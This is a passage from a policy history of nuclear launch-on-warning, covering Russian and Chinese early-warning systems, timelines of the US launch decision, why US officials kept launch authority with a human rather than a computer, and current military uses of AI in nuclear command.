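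Podvig has also changed his mind. The 2001 book he edited called launch on warning a main Soviet option, and in *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (2006) he wrote that both countries had apparently judged the option worth its risks. His later view rests on better evidence, but much of it comes from Khromov and Yarynich, who knew how the system was supposed to work, and leaders might have acted differently in a real crisis. Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed a launch on warning.

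The National Security Archive points out that Soviet nuclear strategy is largely undocumented and considers no answer about it definitive. But it thinks remarks by President Vladimir Putin in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia now plans to launch on warning. Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian general, saw no reason to believe that Russia had dropped any of the Cold War options, including launch on warning.

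Official doctrine has since moved towards Blair's view. The 2020 version already included the condition about reliable data on a ballistic missile launch. The 2024 version added a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles and other weapons, and does not require them to be nuclear. Podvig agrees that this clearly allows launch on warning, but suspects its purpose may be to keep enemies guessing. He sees no sign that the old reasons for waiting have gone. His account of the Soviet period is better supported than Blair's. It is safest to assume that Russia's leaders today have the option to launch on warning, and that outsiders do not know how likely they are to use it.

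### Russian satellites and radars since 1991

The warning system decayed badly after the Soviet Union collapsed, which left several radars in other countries. Blair and colleagues reported that by 1997 only a third of the modern radars were working and at least two of the network's nine satellite positions were empty. In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig (2002) judged that Russia could still detect a massive attack but could not count on detecting individual missiles.

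Russia later replaced most of the old radars and began launching a new generation of satellites, called Tundra. *Route to Armageddon* (Postol, 2022) listed satellites launched in September 2019 and May 2020 as active. Russia launched another in November 2022. Postol, a physicist and long-standing critic of warning systems, believes the new satellites still look across the edge of the earth, as Oko did, and so cannot watch all the oceans.

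He estimated that Russian leaders would have only seven or eight minutes' warning of a submarine missile attack, a quarter to a third of what American leaders would have. But American leaders would have that much warning only of an ICBM attack, not of an attack from a submarine close to the coast.

In February 2025 Podvig wrote that Russia could detect ballistic missiles launched against it and might be able to detect a massive air attack. Russia does not publish how many of its satellites work, so outsiders infer the number from the satellites' movements in orbit. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged the warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. Russian doctrine treats an attack on such sites as a possible reason to use nuclear weapons, but Russia did not use them in response.

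### China's new warning system

For decades China kept a small nuclear force and expected to ride out an attack. It had few missiles ready to fire quickly and no satellites to warn of a launch, so it could not have launched on warning. In 2019 Putin announced that Russia was helping China to build an early-warning system.

According to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military, published in December 2025, China now has infrared satellites in geostationary orbit, known as Huoyan-1, that can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground-based phased-array radars can probably confirm the warning later. The Pentagon calls the resulting option an "early warning counterstrike" and considers it similar to launch on warning.

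If those figures are right, detection and the first alert would take up only a small part of an ICBM's half-hour flight. A missile from an American submarine in the western Pacific could leave far less time. The figures also exclude the time officers would need to judge the warning and leaders would need to decide. The word "reportedly" suggests that the Pentagon is repeating a claim it has not confirmed.

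China also has more reason to launch quickly than it used to. It has built three large fields of missile silos, and the Pentagon estimates that it has loaded missiles into more than 100 of the silos. Silos are fixed targets, so China could lose these missiles if it waits for an attack to land, as the United States and the Soviet Union could in the 1960s. In December 2024 Chinese forces fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training site, which the Pentagon took as practice for launching from silos on warning.

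## Was the human decision the slowest step?

To launch silo missiles before an attack lands, a country has to fit every step of the chain into the flight time of the attacking missiles. The condition is a sum:

detection + assessment + reaching the leader + decision + sending the order + crew action + fly-out ≤ flight time of the attack

Fly-out is the time the missiles take to leave their silos. The attacker determines the flight time by choosing which missiles to fire and from where, so the defender can shorten only its own steps. Taking the decision away from a person would help only if the time it took pushed the total for those steps past the flight time.

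### Seven minutes out of 27

Blair's 2019 timeline for a Russian ICBM attack gives a figure for every step:

| Step | Minutes after the Russian launch | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite detects the launch | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Warning teams make a first assessment | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Officers reach the president and advisers | 4 to 9 | 5 |
| Strategic Command briefs the president | 9 to 10 | 1 |
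| The president deliberates | 10 to 17 | 7 |
| The president states a choice and proves his or her identity | 17 to 17.5 | 0.5 |
| The war room writes and sends the order | 17.5 to 20 | 2.5 |
| Crews check the order and send launch signals | 20 to 22 | 2 |
| ICBMs leave their silos | 22 to 27 | 5 |
| Total | | 27 |

The first Russian warheads land 27 to 30 minutes after launch, so the sum works with at most three minutes to spare.

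Deliberation is the longest single step, at seven minutes, or about a quarter of the total. By Blair's figures, Soviet leaders had about the same share, three or four minutes out of 15. But nobody has measured how long a president needs, because no president has faced this decision. The seven minutes are the time left after the other steps, which take 20. If the war room needed two more minutes to send the order, the president would have five, and a president who decided in 30 seconds would leave six and a half of the seven minutes unused.

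Lewis gives the president only two or three minutes at best to weigh the options. That is at the low end of what Blair's timeline would leave a president who waited for radar confirmation before choosing. In that timeline, ground radars detect the missiles between minute 10 and minute 15, so two to seven minutes would remain. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, estimated that President Carter would have had three to seven minutes if Brzezinski had relayed the false alarm to him.

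Some officials once expected the president to have much more time. According to the National Security Archive, a naval officer, Commander James Martin, told a government advisory committee around 1970 that the president would have "about 20 minutes" to launch on warning. In a 30-minute ICBM flight, that would leave ten minutes for all the other steps, half the time Blair gives for them.

### What a computer would save

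A computer with authority to launch would not need a telephone call, briefing or deliberation. If it acted on the first assessment, at minute 4, it would save the 13.5 minutes between that assessment and the president's authenticated choice. But the first assessment relies on satellites alone. A computer that followed the two-sensor rule would have to wait for the radars, and would save only 2.5 to 7.5 minutes.

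With Blair's figures for the remaining steps, the possibilities are:

| Who decides, and when | Last missile leaves | Time before the first warhead lands |
|---|---|---|
| President, at 17.5 minutes | 27 minutes | 0 to 3 minutes |
| Computer, after radar confirmation at 15 minutes | 24.5 minutes | 2.5 to 5.5 minutes |
| Computer, after radar confirmation at 10 minutes | 19.5 minutes | 7.5 to 10.5 minutes |
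| Computer, on satellite data at 4 minutes | 13.5 minutes | 13.5 to 16.5 minutes |

Of the 13.5 minutes saved in the fastest case, 6 to 11 come from not waiting for the radars to confirm the attack. A president could save those minutes too, by deciding on the basis of satellite data alone. A president who was already on the line and chose as soon as the radars confirmed the attack would be only half a minute slower than a computer that also waited for the radars. That half minute is the time it takes to state the choice and read out a code.

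Saving a few minutes would have some value. A Minuteman's motors burn for about three minutes, during which a nearby nuclear explosion could destroy the missile. In Blair's timeline, the last missiles leave just as the first warheads may be arriving, so some could be lost on the way up. A few spare minutes would protect them and allow for a slow radio link or a crew that had to repeat a step. Launching even earlier would not make the missiles any safer, and would leave less time to discover that the warning was false.

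Speed would also do little to limit the damage from the attack. Blair expects American missiles to hit their targets 50 to 60 minutes after the Russian launch. Arriving 7.5 minutes sooner would not stop Russian missiles that had already left. Odom made a similar complaint in 1979, when the Pentagon added a launch-under-attack option to the war plan. According to the National Security Archive, he told Brzezinski that the option was aimed at empty Soviet silos and some conventional military targets.

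Other steps could also be shortened. Sending the order and having the crews act on it takes 4.5 minutes in total. Completely automating both steps could save almost as much time as removing the president under the two-sensor rule, but it would also remove the crews' checks. Reaching the president takes five minutes, during which nobody is deciding anything, so each minute cut from that call would give the president another minute to deliberate.

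### When submarines attack the command links

An attack from nearby submarines leaves much less time. In 1981 a Pentagon study examined whether the United States could launch under attack if Soviet submarines struck its command posts and communications first. It considered both a surprise attack and an attack on American forces already on full alert.

In the second case, the study put the attacks on the command system 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface of the water. It found no combination of equipment and procedures that would make it possible to assess the warning, make a decision and send the order in that time. The National Security Archive reports that the study rated the chance of assured execution "extremely low".

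The study's window is shorter than the 5 to 10 minutes the Office of Technology Assessment estimated for a submarine missile to reach a coastal target. The study may have been counting explosions high above the country, whose electromagnetic pulse can disrupt communications. A missile can detonate at that height without completing its flight.

Even if the decision had taken no time, the order would have arrived too late. In Blair's timeline, detection and first assessment take four minutes, which is already longer than the 3.5 minutes available, and sending the order brings the total to 6.5. Only a system that also skipped assessment and ordered a launch on the first satellite report could have come close. It would have needed exactly 3.5 minutes, one for detection and 2.5 for sending the order. The crews could act after that, as long as the order had reached them.

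This test is rough because it combines a window from 1981 with steps from 2019. The 1981 steps were probably no faster. McDonnell Douglas' *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), a contractor's study for the government's arms control agency, gives an expected time of one and a half to two minutes for the new satellites to deliver a warning. With that figure, even the system that skipped assessment would have been late.

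A slightly slower attack changes the answer. *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* (Burr, 2012) describes a secret Joint Chiefs of Staff history, which reports that earlier analysts had concluded that warning time could shrink to seven minutes. If the command links failed seven minutes after launch, a computer acting on satellite data could have sent its order half a minute before the failure, but a president following Blair's timeline would need 20 minutes.

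If missiles would arrive in 6.5 to 20 minutes, the time taken by the human steps could determine whether an order got out before they hit. Most of the Office of Technology Assessment's estimates for submarine missiles fall in that range, so these attacks are the best case for the speed argument. Even here, the argument depends on launching without waiting for radar. It also treats the president's time as fixed, though a president under attack would presumably hurry. If officers reached the president in one minute, briefed for one minute and got an immediate answer, the order could leave after nine minutes, soon enough for only some of these attacks.

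The president would also need those minutes to escape. In 1978 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that a president in Washington could command the forces until the attack arrived or try to get away, but not both. According to a Pentagon study of ICBM modernisation from the same year, if communications with the president failed, launching in time would require a quick transfer of authority to a successor who had survived and had already been briefed. The study accepted that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but argued that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

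More time to decide would not necessarily have given a president better information. In 1970 a panel reviewing the Defense Department warned that perhaps no president could be sure an attack was under way, or that retaliation was justified, until nuclear explosions confirmed the attack. Deciding faster would not have reduced that uncertainty.

The Reagan administration tried to make the command system harder to destroy. Its 1983 budget included more than $14.74 billion for command, control and communications. This spending increased the time available to send a launch order instead of shortening the steps, because the order can go out later if the communication links and a lawful successor survive the first explosions.

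The likelihood of the 1981 scenario is also uncertain. Burr asks whether American analysts exaggerated the Soviet ability to paralyse the command system, and points out that American forces could hunt Soviet submarines in the Atlantic. According to the Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, the most credible assessment in the mid-1980s was that the United States could still retaliate with devastating force after a Soviet first strike, although the retaliation might have been less coherent, especially after a surprise attack. This is compatible with the 1981 study, which was about whether the United States could launch before the attack had done its damage.

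### Estimates since 1961

In a bomber attack, the decision would have taken up only a small part of the warning time. In his 1961 letter to Senator Stennis, McNamara estimated that radars in the far north would detect Soviet bombers about two hours before they reached a base in Maine, and almost four hours before they reached the Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Seven minutes of deliberation would have used about 6 percent of the two-hour warning.

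American bombers did not have to wait for the president either, because they could take off without approval, as McDonnell Douglas noted. The president could decide whether to attack during the hours they spent in the air. The Air Force had therefore taken the president out of the urgent part of the process without giving the decision to a machine. In Blair's timeline, American bombers start firing cruise missiles or dropping bombs 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch. The bombers no longer stand on alert, so they would also need time to get ready.

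Missiles removed most of this slack. McNamara assured Stennis that 15 minutes' warning was enough for a response, in which he included launching all the Atlas E missiles and a third of the older Atlas D missiles.

Burr doubts that this was feasible. The first American ICBMs burned liquid fuel and could take up to 15 minutes to launch, the entire warning time. McNamara's calculation could work only if the missiles were already fuelled or if crews began preparing them while the leaders were still conferring. Early preparation was possible in principle, because fuelling a missile does not commit anyone to launching it. The National Security Archive's summary of a National Security Council study from the year before describes the same 15 minutes as hardly enough to assess the situation, decide and send an order.

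The solid-fuelled Minuteman almost eliminated the preparation time. In October 1962 Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert told President Kennedy that once the first 20 missiles were on normal alert, all of them could launch in 30 seconds. The Soviet Union later made a similar change. In the late 1970s the State Department reported that as much as 70 percent of the Soviet ICBM force could be ready to launch in about three minutes.

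With a missile that could leave within seconds, the people and procedures before the launch accounted for much more of the delay. McDonnell Douglas calculated how soon the first Minuteman could escape an attack by submarine missiles, in seconds:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Coastal radars detect the attack and warn NORAD | 200 |
| The Pentagon writes and sends the order | 240 |
| Crews decode, check and carry out the order | 660 |
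| The missile finishes its powered flight | 175 |
| Total | 1,275 |

The total is a little over 21 minutes, not including any time for a decision. Soviet submarine missiles could reach the Minuteman fields in 600 to 850 seconds. They were too inaccurate to destroy the silos, but they could explode high above them, where X-rays would damage any missile launched from below. Planners called this a pindown attack. Even an instant decision would have come at least seven minutes after the first explosion.

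The crews' 11 minutes made up more than half the total, and the study called this delay "the most important and the most surprising" of those after the decision. The interval allowed for the slowest crew because any crew that had not finished its checks was required to cancel the other crews' launch commands. The missiles also needed a common starting time so that they would not interfere with one another at their targets. The Air Force had once set the interval at six minutes, but some crews could not meet it.

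Blair rejected the figure, telling the National Security Archive that launching a Minuteman took three minutes at most, and that 11 minutes may have been the standard in the late 1960s but not afterwards. He had practised launching on warning about a hundred times as an officer between 1972 and 1974. McDonnell Douglas admitted that it had no detailed information about Minuteman's command and control. Its account of the warning radars also seems too favourable. It estimated that BMEWS produced no more than one false alarm in seven years, but Lynn had told Kissinger that the system produced 40 to 50 false reports a year. The two figures may count different things, but the gap is another reason to treat the study's details with caution.

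*The U.S. ICBM Force* (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975), a RAND report, supports Blair's 2019 timeline. It estimated that Minuteman missiles could reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision, and listed burn times for the missile's three stages that total just under three minutes. Subtracting that leaves about four minutes from decision to lift-off, close to the 4.5 minutes in Blair's timeline.

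| Estimate | Decision to lift-off | Decision to end of powered flight |
|---|---|---|
| McDonnell Douglas, 1971 | 15 minutes | about 18 minutes |
| The same, with Blair's three minutes for the crews | 7 minutes | about 10 minutes |
| Builder and colleagues, 1975 | about 4 minutes | about 7 minutes |
| Blair, 2019 | 4.5 minutes | about 7.5 minutes |

Whether a faster decision would have helped against a pindown attack depends on which estimate of the crews' time is right. McDonnell Douglas calculated that satellite warning, which it expected by 1973, would reduce its total from 1,275 seconds to 1,160. If the crews needed three minutes instead of 11, the total would fall to 680 seconds. The president would then have had almost three minutes to decide for the missile fields farthest from the submarines. At the nearest fields, the missiles would still have been 80 seconds late even if he had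 taken no time to decide.

The first explosion was a stricter deadline than the United States faced. To keep Minuteman in its silos, the Soviet Union would have had to repeat the explosions until its ICBMs arrived. McDonnell Douglas estimated that keeping this up for 20 minutes would take 900 missiles on 56 submarines, even on assumptions that favoured the attacker. The Soviet Union had 12 suitable submarines in May 1970. If the deadline was instead the arrival of ICBMs after 30 minutes, the president would have had almost 11 minutes to decide, even with the study's slow crews, provided the satellites were working.

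McDonnell Douglas did not include leaders' time in its calculation because it could not predict how long they would take, even though it considered assembling them the most important delay. After a surprise attack on Washington, finding out who was in charge could take hours. If so, the human part of the process would be by far the slowest, but mostly because of the time needed to find someone with the authority to decide.

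These estimates suggest that the president's deliberation became the longest step partly because engineers had shortened the others. In 1961, preparing a liquid-fuelled missile could take longer than the time any president would have had to decide. By 1975, the work between decision and lift-off took about four minutes.

### The objection to adding up minutes

Chambers and colleagues hold that leaders go back and forth between assessment and options, which is also an objection to the sum. Blair's timeline allows for some of this, since officers update the president with radar data during the seven minutes of deliberation. But if each update took a minute and each response took another, there would be time for only three full rounds.

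Their stronger objection is that the deadline would rarely apply. They describe three situations in which the United States might want to use nuclear weapons quickly. The most likely is a regional war in which an enemy has already used a nuclear weapon. The president might feel pressure to respond within hours or a few days, but the exact minute would not matter. Another is an attempt to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. The third, which the sum describes, is firing American missiles before an attack destroys them. They call this the most dangerous case but the least likely.

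They write that the United States might also have only minutes to destroy an enemy's weapons if it had clear warning that the enemy was about to launch. But the president would then be deciding whether to strike before any enemy missile was launched, and no incoming attack would set the deadline. They are right that the sum is a poor guide to nuclear decisions in general. It is more useful for judging the American warning and launch system, which has to give the president a quick option even in the least likely case.

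They also suggest that better intelligence about an enemy's preparations would let planners develop options, and advisers discuss them, before any missile was in flight. In 1971, McDonnell Douglas likewise expected most of the delay in reaching a decision to disappear after a period of high alert. The president would already be somewhere safe, on the line and familiar with the choices. He or she would mainly be waiting for radar to show whether the attack was real, and a computer that followed the two-sensor rule would have to wait for the same radars.

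A computer that decided instantly would reduce the risk of a useful strike coming too late, which Chambers and colleagues count as a miscalculation. But it would not help prevent a strike based on false information, and it would leave no time for a person to notice the error.

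## Why the United States did not automate the launch

No evidence has surfaced that any American administration gave a computer the authority to launch nuclear missiles, though officials rarely wrote about the idea. From 1958 to 1981 they argued mostly about whether a president should launch on warning, which means firing because satellites and radars indicate an attack. People often confuse this with automatic launch, but a president who launches on warning still makes the decision. Over those years officials gradually accepted launching on warning as an option and still left the order to a person.

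### Bombers that could turn back

In March 1958 the U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* reported that the chief of staff had instructed the head of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) to "automatically launch his alert force" of bombers in a defence emergency. "Automatically" meant that the commander would act on a standing instruction without waiting for Washington, not that a machine would give the order. The chief of staff complained that NORAD could give little warning and that the country had no quick way to reach a decision.

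The bombers would fly under a procedure called Fail Safe. Before take-off, each crew learned a point on its route where it had to turn for home unless it had received a "go" message. In tests, 95 percent of the aircraft received the message. A crew whose radio failed would go home, so a communications failure could weaken an American attack but not start one. By 1961 the first wave would have flown for roughly six hours before reaching its turning point, which gave leaders far longer to check a warning than the flight time of any missile.

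The chief of staff wrote that a false alarm would then not carry "the slightest risk". That was too confident, because Soviet commanders might have detected the bombers and prepared to strike first. But he did not want to treat missiles the same way, because he expected the new warning radars to pick up false targets and missiles "could not be turned back". His caution is strong evidence that the Air Force took the problem seriously, since he was otherwise arguing for faster reactions.

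To make its bombers' response as quick as possible, SAC aimed to keep a third of its aircraft on the ground with weapons loaded and crews ready for immediate take-off, according to a U.S. Air Force history of alert operations.

National Security Council analysts doubted that doctrine would allow missiles to be launched on warning. They called it "essential" to avoid firing missiles on a false warning, and doubted that BMEWS or its successors would be reliable enough to rule one out, according to the National Security Archive. The Bomb Alarm System, which the United States was then installing to report nuclear explosions, could give definitive information, but only after warheads had gone off.

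Other officials assumed that the United States would launch on warning. In 1958 Robert Fearey of the State Department considered a British request to agree on a procedure for deciding whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If sensors detected an attack, he wrote, "there might be time" for the two governments to discuss whether the warning was accurate and whether to launch. The following year Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser, told President Eisenhower that infrared sensors could give enough warning to fire missiles before an attack destroyed them.

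NATO's supreme commander wanted a missile force that could react two to five minutes after a warning. He had also stressed that the force should be able to survive an attack. Gerard Smith, who headed the State Department's policy planning staff, had reservations and asked why such a force would need "instant reaction".

### "Politically unacceptable"

Robert McNamara's reported vow never to launch on warning is the bluntest refusal on record, but the report comes from Jack Ruina's memory of a meeting. McNamara later opposed launch on warning, which makes the story more believable. His department still saw some use in Soviet fears that the United States might launch on warning. Alain Enthoven, one of his senior aides, included "launch-on-warning tactics" in a list of things that gave Soviet planners "a great deal to worry about".

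Planners at the Strategic Air Command (SAC) considered firing on warning in 1968 because they were worried about a pindown attack by Soviet submarine missiles. According to a top secret SAC history (1969), they concluded that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" but that it was "politically unacceptable".

The National Security Archive infers that the political objection was probably the loss of presidential control, though the planners may also have been thinking of Congress and public opinion. When senators raised the idea the next year, the Nixon White House wanted to dismiss it as "dangerous and irresponsible".

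The planners thought the objections might fade as warning systems improved and "national command authority procedures" became more streamlined. The national command authority means the president and the secretary of defense, or their successors. They also wanted missiles that could launch sooner, with new safety rules and crew checklists to match. So although the planners had the strongest military reasons to save time, they were asking for a faster human decision rather than an automated launch.

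### Keeping Moscow unsure

By 1970 the United States worried that a large new Soviet missile, the SS-9, could destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos. In arms control talks that April, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said that new warning systems would let a government launch the missiles in its silos before an attack landed. Gerard Smith, who now led the American delegation, asked whether governments should fire missiles "solely on the possibly fallible reading of signals" from such systems. The senior Soviet officer, General Ogarkov, resented the question and told an American general that, as a military man, he should know the answer.

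Smith admitted that Soviet uncertainty about American plans could have "some deterrent value", but he thought it would be more dangerous if the Soviets misunderstood them. In May he quoted Defense Secretary Melvin Laird's hope that no administration or Congress would ever adopt such a strategy.

Two other members of Smith's delegation were more willing to consider it. Paul Nitze, a veteran of several administrations, called launching on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but thought the vulnerability of Minuteman might force the United States into it. Harold Brown, the future defense secretary, wanted the United States to have the capability without necessarily adopting it as a doctrine, which would commit the president to using it. Having the sensors, procedures and missiles ready would make Soviet planners allow for the chance that their warheads would hit empty silos,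 while leaving the president free to wait.

K. Wayne Smith, an adviser at the National Security Council, objected that even this could encourage either side to act hastily in a crisis. Brown's distinction nevertheless became roughly the American position. In a 1975 RAND report, Builder and colleagues also recommended developing the capability to deter an attack, but they advised against announcing it because opponents would criticize it as dangerous and unstable. They did not think the ICBMs were important enough to justify "such an awesome commitment".

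In December 1975 the National Security Council discussed launch on warning. Fred Iklé, who ran the government's arms control agency, called it "accident prone". Henry Kissinger defended it by separating it from automatic launch, answering that command arrangements could ensure that missiles never left without "presidential authority". He and the Pentagon's leaders mainly wanted Moscow to remain uncertain about whether the United States would launch on warning. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw no disadvantage "if we appear irrational to the Soviets in this regard".

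The Air Force proposed to go further and demonstrate the capability by launching a Minuteman from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in response to a warning from a DSP satellite. Henderson (1976), the Pentagon intelligence office's director for warning, generally supported the plan in *Minuteman Launch on Warning Demonstration*. He thought a launch would "add credibility" to official statements that the capability existed and would calm fears about Minuteman's vulnerability, but that it "could revive emotional responses in Congress".

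Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth cancelled the demonstration. The National Security Archive suggests that he may have found it too controversial, which fits Henderson's warning but is a guess. The plan is weak evidence that the Air Force wanted an automatic launch, because people could have relayed the satellite warning and ordered the test in the usual way.

### Into the war plan

The Carter administration studied launching on warning as a way to protect the ICBMs. In June 1978 Murray, the Defense Department's head of program analysis, sent Brown the *Interim Report on the PD-18 Study Modernization of the ICBM Force* (Murray 1978). The report argued that a president could decide in a few minutes but should not have to. It accepted that the capability might deter an attack by creating "great uncertainty" among Soviet leaders. But it rejected launching on warning as a substitute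 for better-protected missiles, partly because the president and every possible successor would need to know the warning systems thoroughly.

They worried that a president would have to commit the country before having time to judge the attack. Having a computer give the order would not have resolved their concern, because it would have removed the president's judgement altogether.

Leon Sloss, a Defense Department official who led a review of nuclear targets, warned that a launch-under-attack option could cause an accidental war or force a "use or lose" choice on a president who had alternatives. His study still recommended one that used only ICBMs. Brown, by then defense secretary, accepted it as "an interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence" and directed that it be ready in 1981 or 1982. Planners put a version into the war plan sooner, on 1 October 1979.

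The false alarm about a submarine missile off Oregon came two days later. Odom described it in a memorandum to Zbigniew Brzezinski, saying it was background for another memorandum on the war plan. On 8 October, in *Launch From Under Attack*, Odom (1979) asked Brzezinski to persuade Brown to withdraw the option.

Besides doubting the warning system's accuracy, Odom thought an enemy would very probably attack and disable it. He also feared that if the president launched the ICBMs under attack and ordered a larger strike minutes later, explosions from the first strike could destroy American warheads arriving in the second. If news of the option leaked, it would look like an admission that the United States was strategically inferior. Having a president or a computer decide faster would not have solved any of these problems.

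The memorandum probably did not reach anyone beyond Brzezinski, and the option stayed in the war plan. In July 1980 President Carter signed a directive under which launching on warning was not American policy, but planners had to prepare options for it in case an attack threatened the ICBMs.

President Reagan replaced that directive in October 1981 with *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, which kept the policy "not to rely on launching our nuclear forces in an irrevocable manner" in response to a warning. He also wanted Soviet planners to feel "strong uncertainty" about the American response, and required the military to be ready to launch "recallable bomber forces" on warning. The Air Force had made a similar distinction between recallable and irrevocable launches in 1958.

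The words "not to rely on" permitted launching missiles on warning without requiring it, whereas the United States had previously refused to do so. During the 1980s, planners expanded launch under attack to include bombers and submarine missiles because SAC had argued that ICBMs alone could not achieve the war plan's aims.

### The line at irreversible steps

The evidence that officials refused to let a machine order a launch is mostly indirect. Judging by the National Security Archive's descriptions, none of the 34 documents in its collection on launch on warning proposes letting a computer give the order, so none records a president rejecting that idea. The Soviet designers of Perimeter, by contrast, did consider an automatic mode.

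The American documents contain a long series of plans that assume a human would give the launch order. The Joint Chiefs defined launch under attack as something the national command authorities would carry out. In 1987 Reagan signed *NSDD 281*, a directive on nuclear command and control. Its stated purpose was a system that would let him exercise his "authority and direction over nuclear weapon operations".

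The military did make some steps almost reflexive, but people could undo them. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, these steps included starting bomber engines and sending up the president's airborne command post. After June 1980, the Pentagon required NORAD's commander to determine that the country was under attack before anyone went beyond basic precautions, according to the National Security Archive.

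In a memorandum to Carter that month, quoted by Time, Brown wrote that the automated parts of the warning system might produce "ambiguous or misleading indications", but that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information. Secretary of State Edmund Muskie gave the Soviet ambassador a similar assurance, citing the "interposition of human judgment".

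Brown could not have known that there was "no chance". People can stop a false alarm only if they recognise it, and that becomes harder when the plans allow less time and require less proof. Blair argues that putting launch under attack into the war plan weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

### Clifford Johnson's lawsuits

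Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, argued that the human decision had already become a formality. In February 1984, with the support of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, he sued Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger. He asked the court to declare a peacetime capability to launch on warning unconstitutional. His complaint described the capability as "essentially autonomous", because the time to respond was too short for the president or the president's agents to use competent judgement. In his view, this took away Congress's power to declare war and the president's power to command.

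A district court dismissed the case as a political matter, and Johnson appealed. The hearing transcript from the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985) shows that the judges understood the claim in its strongest form, which one of them summarised as a theory that "no human being will be involved in that decision". The government's lawyer, John Penrose, replied that he was not sure this was Johnson's theory, and he did not describe how a launch decision would work.

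Penrose said the issue was whether a court should be considering launch on warning, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the Supreme Court's 1857 ruling on slavery. He said that a missile from a submarine near Washington could land in three minutes, and that the ability to respond might make an enemy think twice. One judge agreed that it could be "a powerful deterrent".

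Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, relied on public information and on the rule that a court reviewing this kind of dismissal must treat the facts alleged in the complaint as true. She did not plan to call military witnesses to testify about their orders. She also said Johnson did not object to missiles that only intercepted other missiles.

The appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 1985 on different grounds. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), it found no evidence that the government had officially adopted a launch-on-warning policy, and noted that federal courts cannot give advisory opinions. By then, the secret war plan had included a launch-under-attack option for six years. Johnson tried again, and in 1988 Judge Beezer of the same court wrote the opinion in another appeal over launch on warning.

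The lawsuits are poor evidence that a computer could launch American missiles, because Johnson offered no proof of the procedures and the courts did not examine them. His argument about time is more persuasive. It resembles Blair's complaint that the process pressures the president, and it applies even if a person gives every order. But a hurried president can still refuse to launch, and an automatic system would remove that option.

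### How well the documents support each reason

The best-documented reason for caution is that a missile cannot be recalled. The Air Force chief of staff, civilian analysts and Reagan all relied on this reason, over 23 years. The danger of false alarms is almost as well documented, but it did not stop the Air Force from planning to launch bombers on warning. The two reasons were decisive only together, because a mistaken launch mattered most when nobody could undo it.

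Officials gave both reasons as arguments against launching missiles on warning, regardless of who made the decision. The reasons apply even more strongly to a computer, which would not check whether a warning made sense. These reasons probably also discouraged automatic launch, but this is an inference.

The evidence that the United States rejected automatic launch to preserve political control is mixed. Kissinger insisted on presidential authority, and the 1978 study objected to forcing a president to decide in minutes. SAC's phrase "politically unacceptable" is less clear. Henderson's memorandum and the RAND report show that officials also feared the reaction in Congress and among the public, so a political objection was not necessarily a defence of the president's role.

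Many of the documents also refer to the value of keeping Moscow unsure whether the United States would launch on warning, but this was mainly a reason to keep that option. Suppose a Soviet attack would destroy 900 of 1,000 Minuteman missiles if they stayed in their silos. If Soviet planners saw a one-in-three chance that the president would launch all of them first, they would have to expect an average of 400 to escape, instead of 100. If the United States announced that a computer would certainly launch them, Soviet planners would have to expect all 1,000 to escape. Deterrence alone could therefore justify automation. American officials chose to keep Moscow unsure, which gave them part of the deterrent benefit and left the president free to wait.

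The United States could leave the launch decision to humans because it had nuclear forces besides its ICBMs. Builder and colleagues did not think the survival of the ICBMs was worth a commitment to launch early, and Nitze listed moving the whole missile force to sea as an alternative. A country that depended entirely on missiles in vulnerable silos would have had a stronger reason to automate the launch.

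The least documented reason is that a computer would save little time. It would save only a few minutes if it waited for radar confirmation, which is a good argument against automatic launch, but there is no sign in these documents that anyone made the calculation at the time. Some officers, including the Air Force chief of staff in 1958 and SAC's planners in 1968, thought the human part of the process was too slow.

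## AI in nuclear command, the rules on it and the case for automation

During the Cold War, early-warning computers followed rules that programmers had written. Machine learning software derives its own rules from examples, and it can sort through far more data than a person. Militaries are starting to use it in and around nuclear command, which has revived the argument over how much of the launch process to automate.

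### What is in use and what is planned

US Strategic Command describes its use of AI in broad terms. In March 2026 its commander said that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and helped it interpret "vast data streams", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball. An earlier commander said in October 2024 that advanced AI provided "decision advantage". At the command's annual symposium, Admiral Richard Correll listed integrating AI among the tasks in modernising the nuclear forces, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*.

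None of these statements names a system or specifies whether the data streams include missile warnings. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes a more modest role for AI. It reports that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Its one nuclear example is cybersecurity for the NC3 network. Both accounts can be right, because Strategic Command could rely on AI to analyse intelligence but use little of it in the systems that carry warnings from satellites to the president. The commander also had a reason to emphasise AI, since the Pentagon was promoting an "AI-first" workforce.

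The warning sensors are already semi-automated. Machines detect and track possible launches, and people interpret the results, as Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. Much of this automation is older than modern machine learning. For example, the PAVE PAWS radars were tracking missiles by computer in 1980.

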